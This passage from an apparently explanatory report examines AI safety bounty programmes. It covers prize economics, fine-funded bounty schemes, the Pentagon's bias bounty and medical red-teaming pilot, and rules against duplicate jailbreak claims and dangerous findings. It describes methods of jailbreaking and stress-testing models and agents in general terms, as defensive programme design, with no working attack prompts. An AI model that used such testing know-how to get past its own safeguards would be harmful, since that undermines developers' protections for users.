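| An independent organisation or government sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the public tries to show that a model crosses them | $1 million | $500,000 |
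| A developer's expert panel judges open submissions | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| About 20 vetted people test a developer's private systems for a week | $100,000 | $260,000 |

The prices are rough guesses. Levermore arrived at $1 million by taking a tenth of the $10 million another researcher had suggested for a trial prize in alignment research, because he thought exposing a dangerous ability was worth less. He expected nobody to win the top prize. If somebody did, the payment would be twice the trial's whole budget, so the organiser would need a reserve or insurance.

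A $1 million prize would also change who takes part. To break even, the researcher who spends 80 hours would need only a 0.8 per cent chance of winning, while someone who spent a full working year of 2,000 hours would need a 20 per cent chance. Prizes of this size could therefore support long professional searches, but they would also attract many people with very little chance of winning.

Levermore had little direct evidence, because only Twitter and OpenAI had run AI bounties that he could study. One researcher told him that OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest was less useful than its other testing. But OpenAI had spent only about two days on the contest's prize criteria, and a tenth to a hundredth as much time on the whole contest as on outside testing of GPT-4, so the comparison doesn't show what a carefully prepared contest could have found.

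Several of Levermore's recommendations have held up well. The researcher who was disappointed by the feedback contest said future entrants should submit several examples of one underlying problem. The DEF CON panel asked for this in 2024 and received some convincing reports. Levermore also thought precise criteria would support larger prizes, and the preset biology challenges now pay far more than OpenAI's open-ended safety programme. He expected safety bounties to do less well than security bounties because AI flaws are harder to fix. Few rewards have been reported from OpenAI's safety programme, which fits his prediction, but the programme's narrow scope may be the main reason.

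His preferred model has made less progress. Gray Swan's 2025 contest came closest to it, because an outside organiser ran it. But the contest tested whether agents would break fixed rules, not whether models had unknown dangerous abilities, and its prize pool was far below $1 million. The biology bounties also use outside testers, but the developers set the questions and decide who wins.

Levermore doubted that bounties would remain beneficial as models became more capable. Someone trying to win a prize might make a model do something dangerous outside a safe test environment, or learn a harmful technique and pass it on. This concern looks stronger now, because OpenAI failed to contain the test that reached Hugging Face, and an amateur working at home could not be relied on to do better.

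He also worried that bounties would keep useful warnings from the public, because people who would have posted a failure online might sell it to the developer instead. The non-disclosure agreements in the biology bounties partly support this concern.

### Making violators pay

The people who break the rules can also pay the reward. David Freeman Engstrom, a professor at Stanford Law School, notes that American governments often paid bounties or fees for public services before they had a professional civil service. California still offers financial rewards to people who sue to enforce its law on toxic chemical warnings.

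The economist Robin Hanson would extend the idea to nearly all crime. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he describes a "fine-insured bounty" system. The state sets a fine and a bounty for each crime, everyone carries insurance that covers even very large fines, and private bounty hunters find and prosecute the offenders. The fine should equal

(harm caused ÷ chance of being caught) + cost of enforcement.

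Suppose skipping a required safety test causes an average of $5 million in harm, one developer in four gets caught, and a case costs $1 million to enforce. The fine would be $5 million ÷ 0.25 + $1 million = $21 million. The developer's insurer would have to pay the fine, so it would want to inspect the developer's testing before selling a policy. The state could then leave many of the detailed rules to the insurer and the developer.

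Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes a version of this scheme for AI, proposes fines for acts such as training a more powerful model than the law allows. Whoever exposed a violation first would receive a bounty paid from the fine. The site would limit the scheme to dangers that could end civilisation, on the grounds that such enforcement is too strong for everyday life.

The size of the bounty is a problem in either version. Suppose a bounty hunter catches the developer that owes $21 million.

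- **If the bounty is half the fine,** reporting earns the hunter $10.5 million. The developer would rather pay the hunter $15 million to keep quiet than pay the full fine, so both gain from blackmail.
- **If the bounty is the whole fine,** that gain disappears. But the developer can now ask a friend to report it first, collect the $21 million and quietly give it back.

*Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a violator could in effect pay the fine to itself. A smaller bounty makes this more expensive but leaves more room for blackmail. Competition between bounty hunters helps with blackmail, since paying one doesn't silence the others. Heavy penalties for secret deals would help with both problems.

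Insurance would also fail for the largest risks. Extinction Bounties expects private insurers to cover people who couldn't afford a fine of tens of millions of dollars. But for an act that might kill everyone, the fine under Hanson's formula would be more than all insurers together could pay. The state would have to cap the fine, so the developer would again bear only part of the risk it created.

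Extinction Bounties proposes large rewards partly to make people in AI companies suspicious of one another, so that nobody dares to break the rules. But employees who fear their colleagues might stop recording or discussing problems, which would be a serious drawback for a company that needs its staff to look for flaws.

Like whistleblower awards, rewards paid from fines suit clear rules, such as a limit on the computing power used for training or a duty to run a certain test, but not matters of judgement, such as whether a model is too easy to jailbreak.

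### What the Pentagon tried

Governments could also fund bounties. Basilowski (2024), in *How Governments Can Leverage AI Safety Bounties*, argues that an open contest can get around the slow bureaucracy and visa problems that keep governments from using outside expertise. Governments can also reward people for finding flaws that harm the public but cost the developer nothing.

In December 2023, the US Congress passed *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E* (2023), part of the annual defence act. It gave the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office 180 days, until June 2024, to develop a bug bounty programme for the general-purpose AI models that the military was building into its work. Under the Act, the office "may" run the programme but does not have to, and the military can adopt a model without offering a bounty for it.

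Congress also weakened a useful rule about contracts. An earlier Senate text would have required every Pentagon contract to allow participation in the bounty, but the final Act requires this only "as may be appropriate". The Pentagon is a large enough customer that it could have made permission for outside testing a condition of sale.

The office opened a public bounty for AI bias on 29 January 2024, about five weeks after the Act became law. DefenseScoop's *Compromise NDAA includes AI bug bounty program, prize competition* reports that the office had asked companies the previous July to set up and run a bias bounty, so the bounty probably would have happened without the Act.

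Participants in the Pentagon's bias bounty tested an open-source chatbot on realistic but invented military tasks. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), the organisers defined bias in legal terms, as a disproportionate effect on a group that federal law protects. Two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, scored the reports and distributed $24,000 in prizes. The top three finders received $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000, and others who passed the qualifying round received $250 each.

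The winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, described the contest in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings went through to the main round. Hoodlet submitted 150 findings in all and won $9,000, or $60 per finding. He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume senior officers were men.

He also found the judging inconsistent. The judges rejected some findings because the model had used words such as "might" or "likely", even when it described women as likely to be caretakers at home. They dismissed others without explanation. Several findings they had already accepted became "Not Applicable" after he asked for their priority to be corrected. Hoodlet is only one participant, but he won, so he had less reason than most to complain.

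Hoodlet blamed some of the trouble on the lack of agreed categories for scoring bias. A legal definition didn't solve this, because a law about unequal effects on groups is hard to apply to one sentence from a chatbot.

He got better results by turning his reports into small experiments, changing one part of the prompt at a time and recording repeated runs. In one test, the model chose the same three people out of five ten times in a row. If every group of three were equally likely, the chance of this would be about one in a billion. That result rules out luck but doesn't prove bias, since the model might prefer the first three names on a list. Changing only a person's sex or age, while keeping the order the same, would distinguish between these explanations.

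The office had promised a second bias bounty, but *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* reports that a search in late 2024 found no information about one. Instead, the office ran an exercise on military medicine with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. More than 200 people, including doctors and health analysts, tested how three well-known language models gave medical advice and summarised patients' notes. The office apparently didn't pay prizes this time, because an announcement reproduced in OrangeSlices' *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* contrasts this exercise with an earlier one that used "a financial bounty".

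The participants reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare* (2025) says officials gave few details and did not name the models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 800 were real or whether anyone fixed them. But the office planned to turn the findings into standard tests for future suppliers, which may be more useful than fixing three models that will soon be out of date.

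This exercise had a clear advantage over the bias bounty, because a doctor can recognise a dangerous summary that a security researcher would miss. It also suggests that a government can recruit expert testers from its own staff without offering a prize. It is less certain whether busy doctors would keep volunteering.

Other governments seem to have done less with bounties for AI flaws, although the evidence is thin. The survey of bias bounties found five programmes, all run by American organisations, but it searched only in English. Britain has recommended bias bounties in its guidance on automated decisions. In 2024, the Indian Forest Service worked with Humane Intelligence on a contest with $10,000 in prizes, but the task was to improve recommendations for planting trees, not to find flaws in an existing model.

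Governments have more readily funded work on related problems in ordinary software. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on events at which British government departments tested advanced AI models. They apparently used the models to search the government's own software, so staff did this as paid work, not for a bounty. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from the US health research agency ARPA-H, describes a contest for AI systems that protect software. ARPA-H committed $20 million to prizes and to helping competitors put their systems to use, more than 800 times as much as the Pentagon's bias prizes. A large prize is much easier to justify for software repairs because organisers can run the program to see whether a repair works.

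### Variants, hoarding and dangerous knowledge

If each successful prompt earns a reward, a finder can change a few words and claim another. The simplest remedy is to pay once for each general method and let finders add examples that show how widely it works. The organiser can test whether two reports describe the same method by training a filter on the first and checking whether it also blocks the second. A broad filter may block two unrelated attacks, so finders should be able to appeal. Hoodlet also advised organisers to announce when they had seen enough of one kind of finding, which would have saved participants a lot of wasted work.

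To discourage careless reports, the organiser could ask for a small deposit and return it if the report is valid. In the earlier example of a ten-minute report and a $1,000 reward, a $50 deposit would raise the chance of success needed to break even from 1.7 to about 6.3 per cent. Like the fee that curl's maintainer rejected, a deposit would deter some people who have found real flaws, and it would be a greater burden for finders in poor countries. The organiser could make the scheme fairer by waiving the deposit for anyone with a previous valid report or a recommendation from a university.

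Finders may also delay reporting a flaw in the hope of a higher reward. Someone who had expected OpenAI to double its biology reward in July 2026 would have gained on average by waiting, if the jailbreak had a better than even chance of still working and being unreported by then. Companies could remove this temptation by promising to pay the difference to anyone who reported a flaw in the six months before an increase. Continuous programmes also help, because finders don't have to save their discoveries for the next contest.

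Paying only the first finder discourages hoarding, but it also discourages long searches, as the table of competitors showed. A compromise is to divide the reward among everyone who reports the same flaw within perhaps a week of the first report. Finders would still risk losing everything if they waited for months, but someone who finished two days late would get a share. The organiser would have to keep new reports secret during that week, or people would copy them to claim a share.

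The most serious objection to bounties is that they pay people to produce dangerous knowledge. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, told Levermore that well-resourced criminals will find a dangerous use anyway, so it is better for honest people to find it first. His argument is strong when the developer can then block that use, but weaker for open-weight models, where the developer may be unable to, and for abilities that criminals would not have thought to look for.

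Organisers can reduce the danger by changing what finders have to produce. For a jailbreak, the target could be a harmless subject that the developer guards with the same kind of filter, so that winning answers contain no dangerous information. The developer would then test the winning methods privately on the dangerous questions. Some would fail, because a filter may work better on one subject than another, and the rules would have to state whether those methods still earn a prize.

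When testing agents, finders can attack accounts they own. ITPro reports that OpenAI's safety programme already requires finders to own any victim account. Searches for unknown dangerous abilities need more protection, with vetted people working inside an isolated system that the organiser controls. Levermore recommended that organisers review once a year whether public testing has become too dangerous. Developers release new models much more often, so it would make more sense to repeat the review before each new model enters the bounty.
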